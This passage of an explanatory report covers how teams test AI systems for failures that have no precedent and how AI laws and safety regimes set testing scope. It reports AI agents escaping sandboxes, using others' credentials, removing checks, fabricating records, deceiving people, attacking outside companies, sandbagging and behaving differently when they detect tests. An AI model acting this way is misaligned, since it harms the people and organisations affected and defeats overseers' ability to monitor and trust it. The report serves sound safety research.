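The reviewers would also need to wait for late disclosures. If a list written in May had included unauthorised entry to a government website, that test would still have looked like a false alarm at the end of August, because the public did not learn of the 18 June Medicare incident until 24 September.

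## What can be tested when no such failure has ever occurred?

Tests based on today's incident record will not cover some of next year's incidents. A team can roughly estimate how many, which helps it decide how much to spend on testing for unprecedented failures.

### How often the next incident is of a new kind

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once. If N₁ is the number of those kinds and N is the total number of incidents, then

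chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

Suppose a record holds 150 incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. Each of those 12 would have been a new kind of incident to someone who had seen only the other 149. That is 12/150, or 8%, of the record, so the next incident should have about an 8% chance of being a kind the team hasn't seen.

The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the incidents. If it divides sandbox escapes by the type of flaw the agent used, and scams by the type of victim, 45 of the same 150 incidents might be the only ones in their categories, which would raise the estimate to 30%. Putting every incident in one category would give 0%, and giving each its own category would give 100%.

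*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical way to choose the categories. A failure can count as new if the developer's fixes for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. Similarly, a test team could count each incident that no test built from the other 149 would have caught. The estimate would then describe how likely the team's tests are to miss the next incident.

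A new kind of incident may combine conditions already in the record, in which case it isn't an unprecedented failure. Suppose nine of the 12 single cases do that, and the other three depend on a condition that no other incident contains. The estimated chance that the next incident is unprecedented is then 3/150, or 2%.

These percentages are loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate lies within

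1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

of the true value. For 150 incidents the margin is 42 percentage points, so the guarantee is of no use for telling a true rate of 8% from one of 30%. It has to hold for the worst possible mix of kinds, and typical errors are smaller, but getting the guaranteed margin down to 5 points would take more than 10,000 incidents.

The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent and come from a mix that stays the same, and AI incident records meet neither condition. If an editor searches for fake election videos and adds 50 to the record, the single cases go from 12 out of 150 to 12 out of 200, and the estimate falls from 8% to 6% although nothing in the world has changed. New models and new uses change the mix itself. The estimate also covers only recorded incidents, and it gives a new style of scam the same weight as a new way for an agent to shut down a hospital.

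### Software, coding agents and driverless cars

The estimate works better where testers control the sampling. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. The "kinds" here are paths through the software's code. Twelve hours into a test of an image-reading library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million.

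*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when a fuzzer has found no crashes, the estimated chance that its next input will reveal something new is an upper bound on the chance that the input will expose an error, since a first error would be something new. But the bound applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer also favours inputs that have produced interesting results, which biases the estimate, although in experiments on six programs the bias shrank as testing went on.

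A related formula estimates the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. With 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, the estimate is 144/16, or 9 unseen kinds. This estimate can be unstable. After 12 hours, the formula implied that the fuzzer could reach about 6,400 paths in total, but after a week that figure had fallen to 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 of those paths.

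Li and colleagues adapted Good–Turing estimation to AI agents. Testers who check the estimate every day and stop as soon as it looks low enough tend to stop when it is low by chance, so the researchers derived an upper bound that remains valid whenever testing stops. The researchers tried the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

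This large amount of testing gives only modest assurance. Only about a fifth of the sessions could have contained a failure, so the chance of meeting a new kind was never much above 20%. The researchers also drew their test sessions from a fixed collection, so the mix of tasks could not change. Their method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if the testers know the difference and every kind of real task has some chance of appearing in the test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from conditions a system has never met to those it has met too few times to handle reliably.

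New kinds of failure keep appearing in self-driving cars. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on their safety for about 30 years, explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the road has a "heavy tail" of situations, a huge number that are each very unlikely but together too common to ignore. In an invented example, a thousand odd situations that each occur once in 10 million miles add up to one every 10,000 miles, and fixing ten of them reduces the total by 1%.

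Many of these situations involve only familiar things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car's training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not in these combinations. By the definitions used here, many of Koopman's surprises are reasonably expected failures, but there are still too many to list. He writes that after spending tens of billions of dollars, companies realised they could not catch every case and now rely on remote staff to help when the software's confidence is low.

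### Hazards in the design of the system

Analysts can also look for possible failures by examining how a system is built, which doesn't require any past incidents. One established method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. They begin by listing the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives orders, and the feedback each receives. For each order, they consider four ways it could become dangerous. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these dangers.

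Here is how the four ways might apply to the office agent, if a monitoring program can pause it.

| How the order becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The monitor does not pause the agent while it copies mail to an outsider |
| It causes harm when given | The monitor pauses the agent halfway through updating client records, leaving half of them wrong |
| It comes at the wrong time | The monitor pauses the agent after the mail has gone |
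| It lasts too long or not long enough | The monitor lets the agent resume before anyone has checked what it did |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. For one of 18 hazards, it examines four unsafe orders in detail. The causes it identifies include a safety team that delays a shutdown because of commercial pressure, a memory reset that leaves information behind, and a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve its work. An earlier safety argument for the same scenario left some of these causes implicit, but it was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison is a weak test of the method.

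Later events provide somewhat better evidence. Two conditions in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, the deception of a real person and the accounts left for later agents, had no clear public precedent in May. But in September 2025 Mylius had described a reviewer under an agent's influence and information that survives from one task to the next. His setting was different, and hindsight makes the match look closer. His example also had at least 24 orders, each of which could go wrong in four ways. That gives roughly a hundred possibilities before anyone considers causes, and some would match by chance. Even so, a team that had tested for these two possibilities would have been better prepared than one that relied on the incident record.

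STPA gives no probabilities, so a team still has to decide which scenarios to test. The analysis also depends on the diagram. If analysts believe that agents are isolated and draw no connection between them, they may never consider what happens when the agents exchange messages, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face breach. Mylius recommends a small trial inside a company, where the staff know how the real system works. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of an online service rather than AI.

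### Past incidents with worse endings

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, recommends taking a past event and working out how it could have turned out worse. He calls the result a downward counterfactual. Investigators usually look for what would have prevented the harm instead, and they may not investigate if the harm was small.

After Hurricane Camille passed near New Orleans in 1969, planners could have modelled the same storm passing over the city and calculated which defences would fail. Similarly, several recent AI incidents did little harm for reasons that might not apply next time.

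| What happened | What limited the harm | A worse version |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code | The maintainer refused | A busier maintainer accepts it, and users install it |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip about a murder | The website marked it as spam | An officer acts on it |
| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email | It never ran them | It runs them for a week before anyone notices |
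| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | The portal held only aggregate statistics | The agent enters a system that holds patients' records |

The team can test each worse version as a scenario and use it to identify the safeguard, or the luck, that prevented that outcome in the real incident. In the first case, the maintainer was the last safeguard, so the team could test whether anything else would have stopped the code from reaching users.

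The exercise can't show how likely the worse version is. Any incident becomes a disaster with enough changes, so the team needs a limit, such as one change at a time. If two barriers would each have failed independently in one of ten such incidents, both would have failed in only one of a hundred, so a scenario that removes both is much rarer than one that removes either alone. The method also won't find a failure that begins in an entirely new way, because each scenario starts from something that happened.

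### Tests that assume the worst use

A capability test measures what a system can do if somebody tries hard to make it do harm. Testers remove its refusals, give it good tools and expert help, and see whether it can complete a dangerous task. They can do this even if nobody has misused a model in that way before. Like engineers who calculate a probable maximum flood, they assume severe conditions without saying how likely those conditions are.

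The largest AI developers have built their safety policies around such tests. Mylius describes these policies as "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular protections if a model reaches a certain capability. The company chooses these capabilities by considering plausible threats that could do enormous damage.

Somebody still has to think of a threat before anyone can test for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

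Capability tests sometimes expose failures that nobody was looking for. The UK institute designed its July test to measure hacking, but the test also exposed unprompted deception. These tests don't measure how many people will try a dangerous use, or how often ordinary safeguards would stop them. And when testers fail to elicit a dangerous capability, better tools or more skilled testers might have succeeded.

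### Auditors that search for violations

AI agents can also search for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes auditor agents that use large amounts of computing power to try to make another model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the surroundings, watches how the model responds, and uses the result to plan its next attempt. Anthropic had developed its own auditing agent by 2025.

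OpenAI uses these audits alongside two other kinds of evaluation. The first is a fixed set of tests, which the company often writes after it identifies a problem. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models cover agents that bypass restrictions, mislead users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, the company can compare successive models and notice if an old problem returns. But fixed tests are a poor way to find new problems, and models can learn to pass predictable tests. Anthropic criticised another common weakness in a paper of 13 November, according to Business Standard. In the paper's example, a test made of single prompts would miss a user who plans a romance scam through a series of harmless-looking questions.

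The second kind is observing models during training and in use, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and turned them off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to create new tests.

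Observation reveals a failure only after it has happened. A rare failure may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss it when it does. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the company from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff use models mainly for research, so their experience may be a poor guide to how models behave in a hospital or a bank.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to observe a new model before release. Researchers take real conversations that people had with an older model, remove the identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They don't have to invent realistic prompts, and they can cover more situations by replaying more conversations. But if the new model can do things the old one couldn't, customers will ask for things that the old conversations don't contain.

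OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were slowing them down, tried to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns some of these findings into fixed tests. The failures resemble ones already in the record by December, including sandbox escapes, reckless searches for credentials and concealed mistakes, so the published examples are better evidence that auditors can find variants of known failures than that they can find unprecedented ones. OpenAI plans to release more results.

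Audit results do not show how often a failure happens in real use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. If an auditor makes 10,000 attempts and succeeds 50 times, the 0.5% success rate describes that auditor's search. Testers who use importance sampling can correct for how much more common they have made the failure, but an auditor that keeps inventing new situations usually can't. An audit that finds nothing may only mean that the auditor was weak or stopped too soon.

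### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing is less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Clues that can give a test away include invented data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting these clues, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

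An experiment in 2025 showed that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, covert actions became more common when researchers removed those remarks from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

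A more recent study found that models can behave worse in tests than in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published on 3 November. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In the test, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases.

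A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When a model correctly guessed that the researchers were testing whether it respected warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that they were testing its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its material, it did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But the result means that a team can't simply assume real behaviour will be worse than the test score and add a safety margin.

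The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so fixed tests may remain useful for comparing models even when the rates they produce are wrong. Estimating an actual failure rate is harder, and so is using Good–Turing on test sessions. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a different mix of tasks, but not for a model that behaves differently on the same task.

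In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns that a model may deliberately underperform on capability tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a dangerous skill can defeat a worst-case test, because the testers set every condition at its most severe except the model's own effort.

Audits can also reveal that the model is being tested, because an auditor that keeps altering the model's environment may leave signs of its work. A model that detects these signs might behave better than it would in a real situation, or break a rule it would otherwise follow. Analysts carry out hazard analysis and downward counterfactuals without running the model, so the problem arises only when they turn a scenario into a test.

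Observation of real use is the method least affected by models believing they are being tested, but the problem occurs there too. In Hsu and Arnesen's sample of real programming work, the models wrote that they were being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. Anthropic's agents made a similar mistake before they attacked real companies.

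## Where do AI laws and other safety regimes draw the line?

Hazard analysis and auditing agents can produce far more scenarios than a team has the resources to test. Laws and industry standards settle part of the choice by listing risks that a developer must consider. Few are limited to failures that have already happened, but they differ in how far beyond the incident record they go and in who makes that decision.

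### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, use wording close to this reference's classes of failure. The amended law, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use a system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any other risks that appear in post-release monitoring data.

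Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If similar products have marked down women, that is a known risk. An employer might use the software's rankings of its own staff to decide whom to dismiss. The company could probably foresee this from how employers behave, even if it knew of no case. If the software failed in a way nobody had considered, the company would have to evaluate that risk once it appeared in the company's monitoring data.

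Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, but the article contains no figure comparable to the 1% flood. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify how small that risk must be.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment this summer postponed the start date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

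Different duties already apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely. Companies releasing new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, so these duties also cover harms that are not in the incident record.

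### How the EU Code uses past incidents

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. A developer that signs the safety chapter must list possible systemic risks, taking serious incidents and near misses into account. The Code also suggests searching incident databases, forecasting technical trends and interviewing experts.

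Whatever the incident record contains, the developer must always include four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer then writes scenarios for each risk and tests the model. The testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, so replaying old incidents would not be enough. For each of the four risks, the developer must also define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached.

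When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer has to add a safety margin, based partly on how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the severe misconduct in its 2026 incidents, which would be a reason for a wider margin next time.

The Code largely lets the developer decide how many scenarios to use and how detailed to make them. One company could test for loss of control by running a single agent in a sandbox, while another could run a thousand agents that can exchange messages. Only the second test would resemble the Hugging Face breach. The Code requires neither, though the EU's AI Office receives a report on each model and could question a narrow choice.

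The experts who led the drafting also warned, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and regular updates to the Code, perhaps every two years.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

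California's SB 53 covers only very severe harm. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

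- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" could exclude some very large harms. If an agent stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but the definition is unclear about whether the thefts would count as one incident.

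SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a catastrophic risk and doesn't require a past example of one. It doesn't prescribe tests. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California officials must consider each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but they don't have to review its definition of catastrophic risk.

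New York first chose a narrower test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that under the earlier version of the RAISE Act, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could foresee a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance, but it would not be probable. The amended Act uses California's definition instead, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

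### Developers' capability thresholds

Since these state laws leave the thresholds to developers, much of the scope depends on company policy. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it considers the threat plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either too sudden or too permanent to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

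OpenAI's "High" threshold is for capabilities that greatly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and its "Critical" threshold is for those that could open a new route with no ready precedent. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An unprecedented failure can therefore bring stricter requirements under this framework if it belongs to a category the company already tracks.

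The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also set thresholds by capability. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. That month, the company applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, without waiting for anyone to use the model in an attack.

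Both companies revise these documents, so a team should check the latest version before relying on a threshold. Such thresholds also tend to measure what a model could do more closely than what it is inclined to do. Two models might be equally good at hacking, but only one might attack an outside company when its task becomes impossible. The EU Code has a similar weakness because it requires risk levels based on capabilities but makes measures of a model's tendencies optional. Several of the 2026 incidents depended on the agents' tendencies as well as their hacking ability.

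### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for car manufacturers published in 2022, requires them to look for hazards they don't yet know about. It covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera failing to see a white lorry against a bright sky. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, based on whether they are known or unknown and whether they are safe or hazardous.

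For known hazards, engineers test the scenarios directly and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards through long drives on public roads, randomised simulations and data from cars already in use. When they discover one, they can test for it directly as a known hazard.

Engineers can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so they set a target for the remaining risk. The standard requires the manufacturer to justify its target but doesn't specify a number, and it allows the search to stop with some hazards undiscovered. Suppose the target is fewer than one hazardous event in 10 million kilometres. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 30 million kilometres without such an event to show this with 95% confidence, as long as the test roads resemble the roads its customers use.

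UN Regulation 157 is more specific because it covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without help from the driver. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To apply this phrase in practice, regulators chose common situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, and calculated which collisions a skilled and attentive driver could avoid.

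In the original 2021 text, the system had to avoid a slower vehicle that cut in visibly if the time left before a collision was more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, in metres per second. The 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a short delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is

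10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.18 seconds.

The system must therefore avoid a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, which leaves 1.2 seconds before a collision. If the vehicle cuts in 8 metres ahead, leaving 0.8 seconds, the formula does not require the system to avoid a collision, but it must still brake hard to reduce the impact. An engineer can apply this rule without finding an earlier crash at the same speed and distance.

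No comparable formula exists for AI agents. Regulators knew how cars brake and how quickly drivers react, and they limited the regulation to motorways. An office agent can run code, send email and write to strangers, so a regulator would first have to decide which situations matter and what a careful agent would do in each.

### Nuclear design-basis events

Nuclear regulators distinguish between accidents that a plant must be built to withstand and accidents that its staff need only prepare for. Design-basis events are in the first group, and engineers must show that the plant's permanent safety systems can handle them. In 2020 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted, for new types of reactor, a method that sorts events by estimated frequency.

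| Class of event | Estimated frequency at one plant |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least once in 100 years |
| Design-basis event | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years |

For natural hazards, American rules have relied more directly on the historical record. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’* quotes an NRC task force on the requirement that designers consider the worst natural events on record at and around the site, and add a margin because the record is short and imprecise.

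The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shows how much depends on which parts of the record engineers use. When the government approved the plant in 1966, its design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, the height a wave from Chile's 1960 earthquake had reached at a nearby port. Later estimates were much higher.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
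| 1966 | Highest wave recorded at a nearby port | 3.1 metres |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's society of civil engineers | 5.7 metres |
| 2008 | The earthquake behind the 1896 Sanriku tsunami, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 metres |
| 2011 | The tsunami that struck | About 14 to 15 metres |

The 2008 calculation transposed an earthquake, much as American engineers moved storms from one river basin to another. A government panel had concluded in 2002 that an earthquake like that of 1896 could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. The plant's owner, TEPCO, ran the calculation but then asked the engineers' society to study the question further, and had not raised the plant's defences by March 2011. The ground around the four oldest reactors was about 10 metres above sea level, so the tsunami flooded their backup power equipment, and three reactors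 melted down.

The NRC task force concluded that the design tsunami had been too optimistic and had not taken full account of the historical record. The 2008 estimate, which used transposition, got the height roughly right, but this was partly luck, because the earthquake that struck had a magnitude of 9.0, far greater than the one in the calculation.

The task force also pointed out that limited knowledge, as well as extraordinary circumstances, can leave a plant facing an event beyond its design, so operators need a further layer of protection. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing all normal and backup AC power along with normal access to cooling water. It made similar requirements permanent in a 2019 rule. Plants keep portable pumps and generators and train staff to use them.

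These preparations can help in an accident nobody foresaw, because operators don't have to predict what would cause the loss of power. An AI developer could likewise practise stopping a thousand agents and cutting off their access to outside systems, whatever had made them misbehave. This would test whether the company could limit a failure it had not imagined, though it would not show which failures are likely.

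The NRC's 2019 rule, which passed by three votes to two, required plants to protect their emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as those assumed in the original design. The dissenting commissioners wanted the equipment protected against the larger hazards that some plants had calculated since Fukushima. Under the rule, a flood more severe than the original design assumed could destroy the equipment kept for responding to it.

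### The regimes compared

| Regime | Must test or analyse | Must only limit or prepare for | May leave out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Risks that remain after design changes | Risks that design or information can't reasonably reduce | The provider, subject to regulators |
| EU Code, general-purpose models | Four fixed risks and any other systemic risk identified | Risks that remain within the safety margin | Risks that are not systemic | The developer, with review by the AI Office |
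| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | No separate class | Harm below 50 casualties and $1 billion | Mostly the developer |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks | Chosen dangerous capabilities | Models that reach a threshold | Capabilities the company doesn't track | The company |
| ISO 21448 | Known hazards, plus a search for unknown ones | Hazards that appear once cars are in use | Unknown hazards, once the estimated risk meets the target | The manufacturer |
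| UN Regulation 157 | Collisions a skilled driver could avoid | Unavoidable collisions, by braking hard | Avoiding collisions no skilled driver could avoid | UN regulators and national approval authorities |
| US nuclear rules | Design-basis events | Loss of power and cooling beyond the design basis | Events rarer than about once in 2 million years, under the 2020 method | The NRC |

The rules for cars on motorways and for nuclear plants give outsiders the most control over the scope of testing. Under the AI rules, the company that pays for the tests makes most of the detailed choices. This is partly reasonable because the company knows the system best. But a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to choose a scope it can test quickly.

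### Does "reasonably foreseeable" require a precedent?

The AI Act's wording suggests that a risk can be reasonably foreseeable even if it has never caused harm. Article 9 lists "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks together. If only risks that had already caused harm counted as foreseeable, the second term would add almost nothing to the first. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page, refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" and does not mention earlier cases.

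The Code supports the same reading for general-purpose models. It calls for precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and for developers to consider the direction of research when they identify risks. The article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, with both precaution and proportionality shaping their duties.

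It is unsettled how much evidence a developer needs in place of a precedent. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so courts have not yet enforced them. Following the Code doesn't settle the matter for signatories either, because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. An expert's warning, a simulated test result and a near miss at another company all make a failure easier to foresee, but the Act does not rank them.

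California's courts have faced a similar question in negligence cases about crime on private property. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), a case about a doctor shot in a hospital car park, the state's Supreme Court rejected a rule that a crime is foreseeable only if similar crimes have already happened there. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), it held that a landlord's duty to hire security guards requires a high degree of foreseeability, which a victim can rarely prove without earlier incidents. The court demands more evidence when a precaution is more expensive.

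A court might or might not apply similar reasoning to AI. If it did, it could require a cheap test for a failure that has never happened, but demand stronger evidence before requiring a very expensive one. SB 53 is about publishing and following safety frameworks, not compensating victims, so its phrase "foreseeable and material risk" need not mean the same thing as foreseeability in a negligence case.

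Courts also decide how specifically a defendant should have foreseen the event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh suffered burns when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unattended manhole. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By analogy, a court might expect a developer to foresee that an agent would break into outside systems, but not which flaw it would use.

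Judges in the Fukushima litigation reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that a government panel's 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require action. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in 2025, holding that the assessment had not given the executives sufficient reason to foresee such a tsunami. The 1896 tsunami was well known, but the judges disagreed about whether the executives should have expected a similar one further south.

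Developers could have the same argument about transposed AI incidents. After the Hugging Face breach became public in July 2026, a developer would find it hard to claim that an agent's attack on an outside company was unforeseeable. The claim would be more plausible for an agent that alters its successor's training data, if no such incident has occurred. But the Code's description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models, so a signatory would have to consider that general risk, though it could still decide that its scenarios need not include tampering with a successor's training data.

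## Should testing stop at what the record supports?

AI laws leave most of the detailed choices to developers, so developers must decide how far their tests should go beyond the incident record. Researchers have debated the closely related question of how much evidence of harm governments need before they regulate AI. Their arguments only partly apply to testing, because a test costs money but doesn't by itself stop anyone from building or using a system.

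### The case for staying close to the record

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic action on unproven AI risks. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without such action. They don't propose limiting tests to recorded failures, but several of their arguments support keeping tests close to those failures.

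One argument for limiting tests to what the record supports is that the probability of unprecedented failures is hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a comparable set of past events, or a precise enough model, for AI catastrophes. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If a team ranked unprecedented failures by these estimates, its choice of tests could depend mainly on which forecaster it asked.

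Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative too. A team that tests for a speculative failure may be spending money on something that can't happen while a known failure goes untested. But testing can also provide the further evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal. Their argument therefore applies more to expensive precautions than to a cheap experiment.

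A scope based on the record is also easier for outsiders to check. If a company says it has tested for a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, a reviewer can compare the test with published accounts and ask why the test used one agent instead of hundreds. If the company says it has tested whether an agent would tamper with its successor's training data, the reviewer has no incident to compare the test with, and could fail to notice that the test is weak or that it is an elaborate test of something impossible.

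Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, to handle many surprises. For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message, without anyone having to predict how a particular model will fail.

They also expect people taking ordinary precautions to notice dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with more important work. The agent incidents of 2026 only partly fit this expectation. Developers responded to them, but many of the agents attacked real organisations during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything.

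### The case for going further

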